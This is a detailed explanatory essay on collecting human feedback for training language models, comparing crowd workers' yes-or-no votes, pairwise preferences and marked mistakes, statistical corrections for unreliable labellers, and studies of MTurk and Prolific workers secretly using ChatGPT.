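The gap between the first two figures exaggerates the advantage of a yes-or-no judgement. Three people answering yes or no at random all agree at least 25% of the time, compared with 1% for three people picking one of ten shapes at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. When three workers split on a yes-or-no judgement, two of them still agree, so pairs of workers agreed on an average of 90% of the moves (85% plus a third of the other 15%). The model's moves were right between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on the round, which gives an alpha of 0.77 to 0.80. For the exact moves, alpha is between about 0.61 and 0.77, depending on how often two of the three workers agreed when the third did not. The advantage in alpha could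 therefore be from almost nothing to about 0.2.

The workers also didn't vote separately on whether the model's move was right. Chen and colleagues inferred each worker's verdict by comparing the worker's chosen move with the model's, so workers who chose the same move automatically agreed on whether the model was right. In a further 20% of turns, the three workers did not all choose the same move, but none of them chose the model's. A vote would record that they agreed the model was wrong, but asking for the correct move also shows that they disagreed about what it was.

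The 93% figure comes from an easier task than finding a false statement in a long answer, which takes much more reading. The player's next message was often something like "no that is another bird, try again", so workers could tell that the player was dissatisfied without studying the shapes.

The workers were also a selected group. They needed a 98% approval rate, at least 1,000 approved HITs and an address in a mainly English-speaking place. They watched a video and passed a quiz before playing, then read detailed guidelines and passed a second quiz before judging moves. Chen and colleagues recruited 33 people this way and paid 6 to 8 cents per judged turn, or about $16 an hour. High agreement in this group doesn't show how well unselected workers would have voted.

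Chen and colleagues used these judgements only for evaluation. For training, the original IDEFICS2-8B classified the players' messages as positive or negative feedback on the model's moves. In the best-performing version, the researchers trained the model on the moves that received positive feedback, and the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds of play and retraining. To check whether the players had simply become better at the game, they brought back the initial model, which they had prepared with a small set of games between people, in the last round. It completed only 33%. Adding a neutral category produced cleaner data but less of it, and Chen and colleagues found that more data with slightly more noise worked better. A rough yes-or-no signal can therefore train a model well when there is plenty of it, at least in a game with a definite right answer.

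### Marking the mistakes

Detailed feedback could also work on MTurk. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asked workers to mark mistakes in a model's answers to factual questions. The workers saw the question, passages from Wikipedia, the model's answer and an answer written by a person. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and statements that were false or unsupported by the passages. They also marked important information in the passages that the model's answer had left out, and wrote a corrected answer.

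The researchers gave applicants a trial of five questions, reviewed about 70 submissions by hand and chose 15 workers. They checked the work and sent the workers comments throughout. Pay averaged $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour.

The same workers also compared four answers to each question, judging all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. Each task took about six minutes per question, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. But in that time, a worker either marked up one answer or produced six preference labels. A requester who needed only one comparison per question could have paid for less time.

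Two workers marked the same 300 answers to measure agreement. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers counted only whether a given part of the answer contained a mistake:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is this part of the sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | 0.66 |
| Does this sentence contain a false or unsupported statement? | 92% | 0.8 |
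| Is important information missing from the answer? | 85% | 0.60 |

The alpha values are based on the assumption that mistakes were about as common in these answers as in the rest of the data. Wu and colleagues found lower agreement on the pairwise comparisons, which they attribute to the less concrete instructions. All three judgements in the table are answers to yes-or-no questions, so the reliable part of the detailed feedback was a set of votes, each on one kind of mistake and mostly about a small piece of text.

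Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, one for each kind of mistake, and a fourth on the preference labels. The first three predicted the workers' judgements with 70% to 78% accuracy, compared with 57% for the preference model. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the detailed labels were more accurate. For example, the pairs for testing missing information came from an automatic comparison with the workers' corrected answers.

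The researchers then trained one language model with the three detailed reward models and another with the preference model. On 200 test questions, the first model made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant text. Workers found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The overall result was much closer, with workers preferring its answer in 30.5% of cases, the other model's in 24.5%, and neither in the rest. Chance could easily produce this difference of 61 wins to 49. The same group of workers had provided the training feedback, so they may have been especially alert to the mistakes their feedback had covered.

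Marked mistakes give a requester more to check than a vote does. Highlighting a false date shows that a worker read that sentence, whereas a "no" vote may be a guess. Clark and colleagues could use participants' written explanations to identify careless work. But checking criticism takes the requester's time, which was manageable with 15 workers and would have been much harder with hundreds.

### Workers with different standards

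Workers who read equally carefully can still disagree about how good an answer must be to be acceptable. If one accepts 80% of answers and another accepts 40%, their votes will often differ even if they rank every answer in the same order. Comparing two answers avoids this problem because the worker applies the same standard to both.

The story experiments show how much a second text can help. Workers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2's stories scores close to those for human stories. Karpinska and colleagues then paid other workers 35 cents to rate a human story and a GPT-2 story in the same HIT:

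| Stories rated side by side | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |

The workers now scored the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, as the teachers had. The change came mainly from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance score had been 3.44 when workers saw its stories alone. Agreement between workers remained poor, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.20. The workers rated each story instead of choosing between them, so a requester could keep the vote and show a second answer for reference.

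*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) argues that individual ratings often misrepresent people's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recruited 100 MTurk workers, at $5 each, to evaluate stories, and kept the answers of 90. Each worker read five stories by a person and five by each of four versions of GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). The worker then estimated the chance that one writer was better than another, and rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5.

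From earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected workers to prefer each version to the next smaller one, to prefer the human stories to Ada's, and to like the human and Davinci stories equally:

| Writers compared | Expected result | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | first better | 69%* | +0.64* |
| Curie and Babbage | first better | 63%* | +0.32 |
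| Davinci and Curie | first better | 58%* | +0.24 |
| Ada and human | second better | 42%* | −0.82* |
| Human and Davinci | no difference | 54% | −0.39* |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold. The estimated chances matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two. Workers even rated Davinci's stories above the human ones.

This is weaker evidence against ratings than the totals suggest. The ratings were based on one story per writer and the estimated chances on five, so the second method used more information. The rating results for Curie and Davinci were also in the expected direction, but not statistically significant. The experiment did not test choices between two stories, because workers compared writers after reading several examples of each. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise choices between individual texts,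 noting that a model might win most such comparisons and still be the worse choice because it sometimes fails badly. Acceptability votes would count those failures directly.

Their mathematical objections also apply to votes. If one worker gives scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100 on the same scale, the average depends too heavily on the second. The scores can be combined if all workers agree on the best and worst answers and give those the same scores. A requester can get closer to this by showing workers a perfect example and a terrible one. This is feasible for translation but not for stories, because good stories can differ greatly. For acceptability votes, the most useful examples would be answers that barely pass or barely fail.

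Votes also don't distinguish between answers on the same side of the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 5 out of 10. One model always writes answers worth 4.9, while another writes answers worth 5.1 half the time and 0 the rest. The first model gets no yes votes and the second gets 50%, although the first model's average quality is nearly twice as high. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that five-point ratings can cause similar reversals, but only when the two models' average quality differs by less than one level of the scale. With only two levels, the difference can be up to half the scale.

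### Training a model on votes

The simplest way to train on votes is to fit a classifier, a model that predicts whether a worker would say yes. It gives each answer a score s, and converts the score into a probability with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The loss is −log P(yes) for a yes vote and −log(1 − P(yes)) for a no vote. If 78% of workers accept an answer, the best-fitting score s is log(0.78/0.22), or 1.27. If 95% accept it, s is 2.94. Developers can use s as the reward when they train the language model.

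A requester who knows which worker cast each vote can also subtract a number for that worker's strictness from s, so that the workers' different standards account for part of the disagreement. *NANO* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) went further and trained a separate model for each of two people, who rated how well sentences fitted their own idea of words such as "surprising". The paper reports that 64 labels from each person were enough to capture differences between their preferences. Two people are too few to show how well this would work for a large pool.

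Developers can also train the language model on votes directly, without a reward model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, despite their criticism of individual ratings, later helped to develop a method that does this, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, in *KTO* (2024). It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. The method starts from r, the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss as

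λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) for an acceptable answer

λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)) for an unacceptable answer

Here σ is the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and z₀ is a reference point that reflects how far the model as a whole has moved from where it started. The number β sets how sharply the loss responds to r, and λ_D and λ_U weight the yes and no votes. With β and both weights at 1, an answer whose r is 1 above z₀ has a loss of 0.27 if the worker accepted it and 0.73 if the worker rejected it. Training therefore makes accepted answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

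KTO handles wrong labels differently from the usual reward model. Differentiating the loss shows that, with equal weights, a yes vote and a no vote on the same answer have equal and opposite effects on training. The model therefore follows the majority, which cancels out scattered mistakes but also overrides any minority with different standards. In a reward model trained on preferences, a wrong label on an easy pair has about twenty times as much effect as a correct one. The weights in KTO also determine how many workers must accept an answer before training makes it more probable. If yes votes have a weight of 4 and no votes a weight of 1, more than a fifth must accept it. Developers adjust these weights when one kind of vote is much more common, and *SLIME* reports that KTO can handle extreme imbalances.

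KTO matched or outperformed preference-based methods in its developers' experiments, but it did worst of the three training methods that Chen and colleagues tried. One version began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select", perhaps because the researchers retrained the same model several times. They suspect that further tuning could reduce or remove the problem.

Developers also have to decide what to do with rejected answers. Chen and colleagues got their best results by leaving them out. A no vote on one move doesn't show which of the many other moves would have been right. Fan and colleagues argue against discarding rejected sentences, because a weak model at first produces few good ones to learn from. Their method makes the alternatives to the rejected words more probable. Criticism is most useful for rejected answers because it can identify the faulty sentence or supply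 a correction.

### When a vote is enough

Simple votes become less useful as a model improves. If 90% of its answers are acceptable, both answers in a random pair will be acceptable 81% of the time. Accurate votes will then be yes for both, even if one answer is far clearer. Workers' standards differ, so a better answer can still get more yes votes by satisfying more of the strict workers. But if 95% of workers accept one answer and 85% accept another, a requester needs about 140 votes on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Preference labels are much better suited to choosing between good answers.

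Votes are better than comparisons at finding answers that nobody should use. The workers who labelled Anthropic's harmlessness data often had to choose between two bad replies. If they had voted on each reply, they could have rejected both.

No published experiment appears to compare votes, preferences and detailed feedback from the same MTurk workers on the same answers. The case for votes therefore rests on separate studies with different tasks and workers. Chen and colleagues studied moves in a game, and Wu and colleagues chose 15 people from about 70 applicants, so the difference in their agreement figures can't be attributed to the form of the feedback.

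Votes probably suited MTurk when workers could check an answer against a stated rule, such as that it must follow an instruction or must not contradict a supplied passage. They were a poor choice for stories and other texts without a shared standard, and for ranking answers that were all good. A vote also saves less work than it seems to when workers have to verify facts, because an honest voter must read the same passages as someone who marks the mistakes. Requesters who needed more detail could ask several narrow yes-or-no questions about each answer, which kept the rules simple while showing what was wrong.

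## Careless work or real disagreement: an audit of inconsistent labellers in 2026

When two workers choose different answers, one may have been careless, they may want different things, or neither may have an opinion and both clicked because the task required it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out which of these happened before they combine the labels. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means training a model on people's judgements. Their audit, which appeared in April 2026, looked for people who had contradicted themselves.

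### Where the ratings came from

None of the ratings came from MTurk. Both of the collections in the audit recruited people through Prolific.

The first collection is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They paid 1,500 people £9 an hour in late 2023 to hold conversations with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the best-rated model, which gave two answers to every later message. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep each answer to 50 words or fewer.

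For the other collection, described in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the United States $15 an hour to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant. Participants scored from 0 to 100 how harmful a helpful and accurate reply would be, without seeing any reply. Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests to study disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues picked these collections because in them the same person had rated identical or similar items. In the more widely used preference datasets, labellers seldom see the same item twice.

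### From no opinion to a real preference

The audit sorts answers by how much they reveal about what a person values:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. One participant scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A participant gave 87 and 54 to the same non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
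- A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention. When a model merely repeated the user's message, one participant scored the reply 47 and then 1.
- A genuine preference is a view that the person really holds, though it may not be settled yet.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that looked random.

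In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant had given the same model's identical answers to identical messages scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference. By this count, inattention explains few of the contradictions. But they classified cases largely by judging whether anyone could have a preference about the text, so they counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The participant who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may equally have moved the slider without reading. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what people were thinking. They also say that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, but they give no figures.

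Some of the 44 cases may come from a single comparison rather than separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same reply to "thank you" twice. A participant who saw two identical replies may have assumed they were supposed to rank them.

### How often people contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

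The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 pairs of ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these the researchers expected one request to score higher. In one such pair, the first request asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic version. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the participant gave a clearly higher score to the request the researchers considered worse.

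The other three pairs of requests are better evidence, because the two versions in each pair were the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. On average, participants scored the first version of the reactor request 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

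In a further check, the paper reports an inconsistency rate of 54.9% for PRISM, based on 43,933 pairs. Participants sent only about 27,000 messages, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same message, which Kirk and colleagues had asked people to tell apart. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs seems to have the same flaw.

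### The effect of removing inconsistent people

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. The effects appear smaller in the detailed results.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided how much a person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of requests, and counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a person's ratio, so a requester could not have screened for consistency by asking people about themselves.

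The researchers then repeatedly drew five people at random and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of the two, 28 of 150, is close to 18.6%. Many of the requests were deliberately borderline, so a small change in scores could reverse the verdict.

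The more consistent half of the labellers rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Since the halves are about equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of care. Suppose five requests about children range from safety advice to grooming. A careful reader might score them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 100, while someone who reacts only to the word "children" scores them all 90. The careful reader's scores vary far more within the theme, so the ratio can make them look less consistent. The less consistent half may therefore include both careless people and people who judged each request separately and found fewer of them harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing anyone on this basis would improve a reward model.

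The audit's percentages can't be applied to MTurk. Its Prolific participants were paid by the hour and rated answers with sliders, while MTurk workers who chose between answers earned more by hurrying. A slider also records changes that would not affect a choice. Someone who scores an answer 85 one day and 70 the next still prefers it both times to an answer they score 40. But MTurk workers also had to choose between answers when they had no preference, so the audit's question applies to their labels too.

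### Estimating each worker's error rate

A requester who already has the labels can try to correct them statistically. The standard method for tasks with one right answer is Dawid-Skene, which two statisticians, Dawid and Skene, published in 1979. It needs several workers' labels on each item, but no answer key. For yes-or-no votes, it works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by taking the majority vote.
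2. Compare each worker's votes with these guesses to estimate how often the worker says yes when the truth is yes, and no when the truth is no.
3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five people vote on a large number of items. Three are careful and right 90% of the time, one clicks at random, and one has misread the instructions and reverses the labels, so is right only 10% of the time. The majority vote is right 86.4% of the time, which is worse than one careful worker. The estimates improve quickly all the same:

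| Worker | True accuracy | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful worker | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| Worker who reverses labels | 10% | 23% | 12% |

The first estimate flatters the random clicker, whose own vote helped to decide the majority. After one round of reweighting, the guessed labels are right 97.2% of the time, because the other two workers can no longer outvote a majority of the careful ones. (These figures treat each guess as certain. The full method keeps a probability for each label.)

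The calculation works because most workers are careful and make independent mistakes. It also requires a true label. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) explains that such methods assume a unique right answer and don't suit tasks with several acceptable ones.

### The same method for comparisons

In 2013, Chen, Bennett and colleagues combined this approach with the Bradley-Terry model in a method called CrowdBT. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that answer A beats answer B, and let η_k (eta) be the reliability of worker k, from 0 to 1. Then

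P(worker k says A) = η_k × p + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p)

Worker k's reliability, η_k, is the probability that the worker chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts rather than doing the opposite. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out for the same formula that even a worker with a reliability of 1 sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, because the model allows for uncertainty when two answers have similar scores.

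Suppose A is clearly better, with p = 0.9:

| Worker | Reliability | Chance of saying A |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% |
| Random clicker | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 50% |
| Reverses the labels | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% |

Suppose the requester knows these reliabilities but not p. The careful worker says A, and the other two say B. A simple count favours B by two to one. Under the formula, however, these three choices are about 38 times as probable if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.1, because the random clicker's choice has no effect and the reversed B counts as a vote for A.

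The formula also fits people who read most pairs and click at random on the rest. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs has a reliability of 0.9, and will never choose the better answer more than 90% of the time, however large the reward gap. The formula that Shejole and colleagues use better describes someone who reads everything but judges poorly. It multiplies the reward gap by the worker's reliability, so anyone whose reliability is above zero becomes almost certain to choose correctly once the gap is large enough.

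The requester has to estimate the reliabilities and rewards together. According to Shejole and colleagues, CrowdBT needs test questions to set its starting values. When there are few comparisons, CrowdBT also adds made-up ones. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes how an imaginary perfect worker compares an imaginary item with every real one and records one win and one loss each time. This stops an item with few comparisons from getting an extreme score.

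Shejole and colleagues tested these methods on 250,249 comparisons in which people had judged which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model put 79.0% of pairs in the right order, while CrowdBT and the researchers' new method both reached 79.2%. The gain was small partly because the worst workers had already failed test questions and been removed. On 11,763 comparisons of how difficult reading passages were, the ordinary model scored 68.0%, the new method 69.6% and CrowdBT 70.0%. The ordinary model fell well behind on the faces only when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers.

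Preference labels for language models are harder to correct in this way. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, whereas a chatbot answer often appears in only one. Faces also have a true age to check labels against. The requester must also know who gave each label, and the public files of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, don't record this.

### The careful worker who disagrees

CrowdBT assumes that careful workers would all rank the answers the same way. Suppose one worker reads everything but prefers short answers, while the rest prefer long ones, and so disagrees with them on four of every ten clear pairs. CrowdBT will give this worker a reliability of about 0.6. A choice by a worker with a reliability of 0.95 can change the odds in favour of an answer by a factor of up to 19, but this worker's choice can change them by a factor of only up to 1.5. The method therefore gives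 this worker's choices little weight, even on pairs where length doesn't matter and one answer contains an obvious mistake.

The result is worse if every pair differs mainly in length. The worker's reliability then falls towards zero, and the method counts each vote for a short answer as evidence for the long one.

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that noise models with extra terms for each person could handle inconsistent answers. They reply that a requester should leave out non-attitudes but keep genuine minority views. A low reliability score doesn't show which of the two an answer is.

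### Repeat questions

Agreement measures a worker against other people. A requester can instead show a worker the same pair again later, with the sides swapped, and check whether the worker makes the same choice. The table compares the two checks for workers labelling alongside the imaginary pool from the first section, where 78% of labels are right:

| Worker | Repeats own choice | Agrees with another label from the pool |
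|---|---|---|
| Careful, right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 70% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% |
| Equally careful, but with different tastes on 40% of pairs | 74.5% | 54% |
| Equally careful, but reverses the labels | 74.5% | 30% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% |

Agreement with other workers hardly distinguishes a careful dissenter from someone who clicks at random, while repeat questions separate the two clearly. But a worker who always picks the longer answer scores best on repeat questions, assuming that length is unrelated to quality. Careful workers' scores on these questions are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that mistakes on the second reading are independent of those on the first. Workers may instead remember their first choice or misjudge the answer in the same way.

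A requester needs more repeated pairs than test questions with known answers to identify random clickers. If workers must repeat their choice on at least 13 of 20 pairs, about 89% of careful workers pass, but so do 13% of random clickers. With 20 test questions and a pass mark of 16, only 0.6% of random clickers pass. However, repeated pairs don't require anyone to establish the right answers first.

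Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 5%, a worker would have to label 400 items to produce 20 repeats. Anthropic's most active workers each did thousands of comparisons, enough to reach that number. In the story-rating experiments, most workers did only one or two HITs, far too few for repeat questions to be useful.

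If a worker is consistent but often disagrees with others, a few test pairs in which one answer contains a mistake anyone could verify, such as a wrong date, would help to explain why. A careful worker who disagrees with the others will reject that answer, while one who reverses the labels will choose it. Neither the consistency check nor the test pairs will catch a worker who takes "helpful" to mean reassuring when the requester meant informative. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing some of the labellers to find such misunderstandings.

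### Training that allows for wrong labels

Developers who don't know which worker gave which label can still allow for errors in training, by using the CrowdBT formula with the same reliability for everyone. In the imaginary pool, a fifth of the labels are random clicks, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.9. The reward model then looks for the p that satisfies

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.78

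The solution is p = 0.85, so the reward gap is 1.73, the same as with careful workers alone. Ordinary training gives 1.27. The adjusted formula also reduces the damage from a single wrong label. When the model already scores the better answer 3 points ahead, a wrong label pushes about twenty times as hard as a correct one under ordinary training, and about six times as hard under the adjusted formula.

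But the developer has to guess the reliability, and a wrong guess distorts the rewards. In this example, a guess of 0.85 gives p = 0.9 and a gap of 2.20, which is too large.

The studies of HH-RLHF described earlier suggest that correcting suspect labels helps, but by widely varying amounts. Reversing them clearly improved the model in *RLTHF* (2025), while Song and colleagues (2026) gained very little accuracy by repairing or removing them. Neither method used information about individual workers. Shejole and colleagues' method does, but they leave its use in training language models to future work.

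Noise-tolerant training also treats real disagreement as error. Suppose everyone reads carefully, and 70% prefer a detailed answer while 30% prefer a brief one. With reliability set to 0.9, the model's estimate of the share who prefer the detailed answer rises to 75%, and the reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.10.

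## Workers who used language models, and the end of the platform

The checks described so far are mostly meant to detect workers who skip the reading. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, workers could also give the task to a language model and submit its answer. Such a worker could pass test questions and agree with careful workers, but the label would not record a person's preference.

### The summarisation task of June 2023

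The best-known estimate of how many workers did this comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023). They asked MTurk workers to condense medical paper abstracts of about 2,000 characters into summaries of around 100 words. The task paid $1 and was expected to take four minutes. The researchers chose it because it is laborious for people and easy for language models. They also had summaries of the same 16 abstracts that people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

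General-purpose detectors worked badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on the abstracts, 128 of the summaries from 2019, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the workers' instructions. The classifier correctly labelled about 99% of summaries held back from training, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

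The estimate depended on the classifier's threshold. The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% and 20% to 45% respectively.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier rated all five as human at the stricter threshold. This is weak evidence that it rarely flags human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still rate all five as human about a third of the time. The pasted text is better evidence. In 13 cases it had little in common with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of these. Some of those workers may have written their summaries in another program, but that wouldn't explain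 why the text resembled ChatGPT's.

When Amazon announced MTurk's closure in August 2026, Mint, an Indian newspaper, wrote that as many as 46% of MTurk workers had used AI models to complete tasks. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* gave the figure as 46% of "surveyed workers". Both are wrong about the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who did not survey anyone about AI use. The 46% figure is the higher of their two estimates for a few dozen people doing one task that suited language models unusually well. They were unsure how far the result applied to other tasks, and they did not study preference labels.

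### Requests and obstacles

The same three researchers and three colleagues repeated the task on Prolific four to six weeks later. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), they estimate that 33% to 35% of 161 workers used a language model, depending on the method of calculation. The article came out in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in February 2025, but a preprint with the same title had appeared in October 2023, so the figures describe the first year of ChatGPT.

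In a second experiment, the researchers divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task. They directly asked some workers not to use language models, hinted at this to others by asking them to write "in your own words", and did neither for the rest. They also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

An estimated 27.6% of workers used a model when they faced no request or obstacle. This fell to 15.9% among those who were asked directly not to use one and saw the abstract as an image. The hint alone had no significant effect. Workers underreported their use. Of the 31 identified by the most reliable signs, such as impossibly fast work or pasted remnants of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using a model.

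These measures also had drawbacks. Disabling paste removes one of the best clues that a worker used a model, and workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important words in their summaries. Images became a weaker obstacle once chat programs could read them, which ChatGPT began to do in September 2023.

### Why a click is harder to check

Detecting machine-written summaries requires text to examine, but a preference label only records which of two responses a worker chose, and a language model's choice looks the same as a person's. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about multiple-choice labelling in general. A requester could record whether a worker copied the two responses from the page, but a worker could avoid detection by taking a screenshot or using a browser tool that reads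 the page.

Agreement between workers doesn't reveal the copying either. Suppose a fifth of the labels in the imaginary pool from the first section come from workers who copy one language model. The model picks the better answer 80% of the time, always gives the same label to the same pair, and makes mistakes unrelated to people's.

| Source of a fifth of the labels | Whole pool right | Two labels on a pair agree |
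|---|---|---|
| Careful workers, like the rest | 85% | 74.5% |
| Random clickers | 78% | 66% |
| Workers who copy one model | 84% | 74% |

A pool that includes workers who copy a language model's choices looks almost as good as one with only careful workers. But because the copiers all make the same choice, they distort the labels just as workers who always pick the longer answer do, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. If there are enough copiers, the model's choice wins even on pairs where most people would choose the other answer.

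Test questions do little to catch workers who use language models, since a model can easily spot an answer to the wrong prompt. A requester who judges workers by how often they agree with a language model, as *AlpacaFarm* did with GPT-4, would rate a worker who copies a model's answers very highly.

A developer who wants a model's opinion can get it more cheaply from the model itself, and some preference datasets openly use machine labels. When workers copy a model, the developer pays for human judgement and doesn't know which labels are human. The Prolific summaries suggest that such labels would also vary less. The summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of the important words than the others (40% compared with 31%), but they were much more alike. Uniformity may be welcome in summaries, but it would make preference labels less useful, because they are supposed to show where people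 differ.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect workers who copy a language model, even when workers submit only labels and no text. The requester has a language model label the same pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, the requester compares how often two workers agree on the same pair with how often their answers match on different pairs. A worker who copies the model gives the same answer throughout a group, so their answers match other workers' no more often on the same pair than on different pairs.

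With the accuracy figures used above, and the better answer equally often on either side, a worker's score against a careful colleague would be:

| Worker | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 74.5% | 59% | 0.16 |
| Copies the model | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the requester didn't sort the pairs by the model's choice, agreement on different pairs would be 50% for everyone. The copier would then score 0.21, close to the careful worker's 0.25.

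The method works less well if workers use a different model from the requester's, because their answers can agree with one another in ways that the requester's model doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters. They conclude that it can catch people who copy or click at random on some items. It may fail against someone who reads a pair before deciding whether to use the model's answer. It also needs several workers per pair, so Anthropic could not have used it on conversations that each had only one labeller. A worker whose honest preferences match the model's answers would also get a low score.

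### Automated answers in 2025 and 2026

Later studies report very different rates of language-model use, and none of them measured it in preference labelling on MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a series of surveys with 250 people in total. The share of answers written with a model's help ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. The surveys also differed in length and in whether they asked people not to use AI, so the platform alone may not explain the gap. Measures against model use reduced it but did not necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but this would reveal little about preference labelling when workers answer with a single click.

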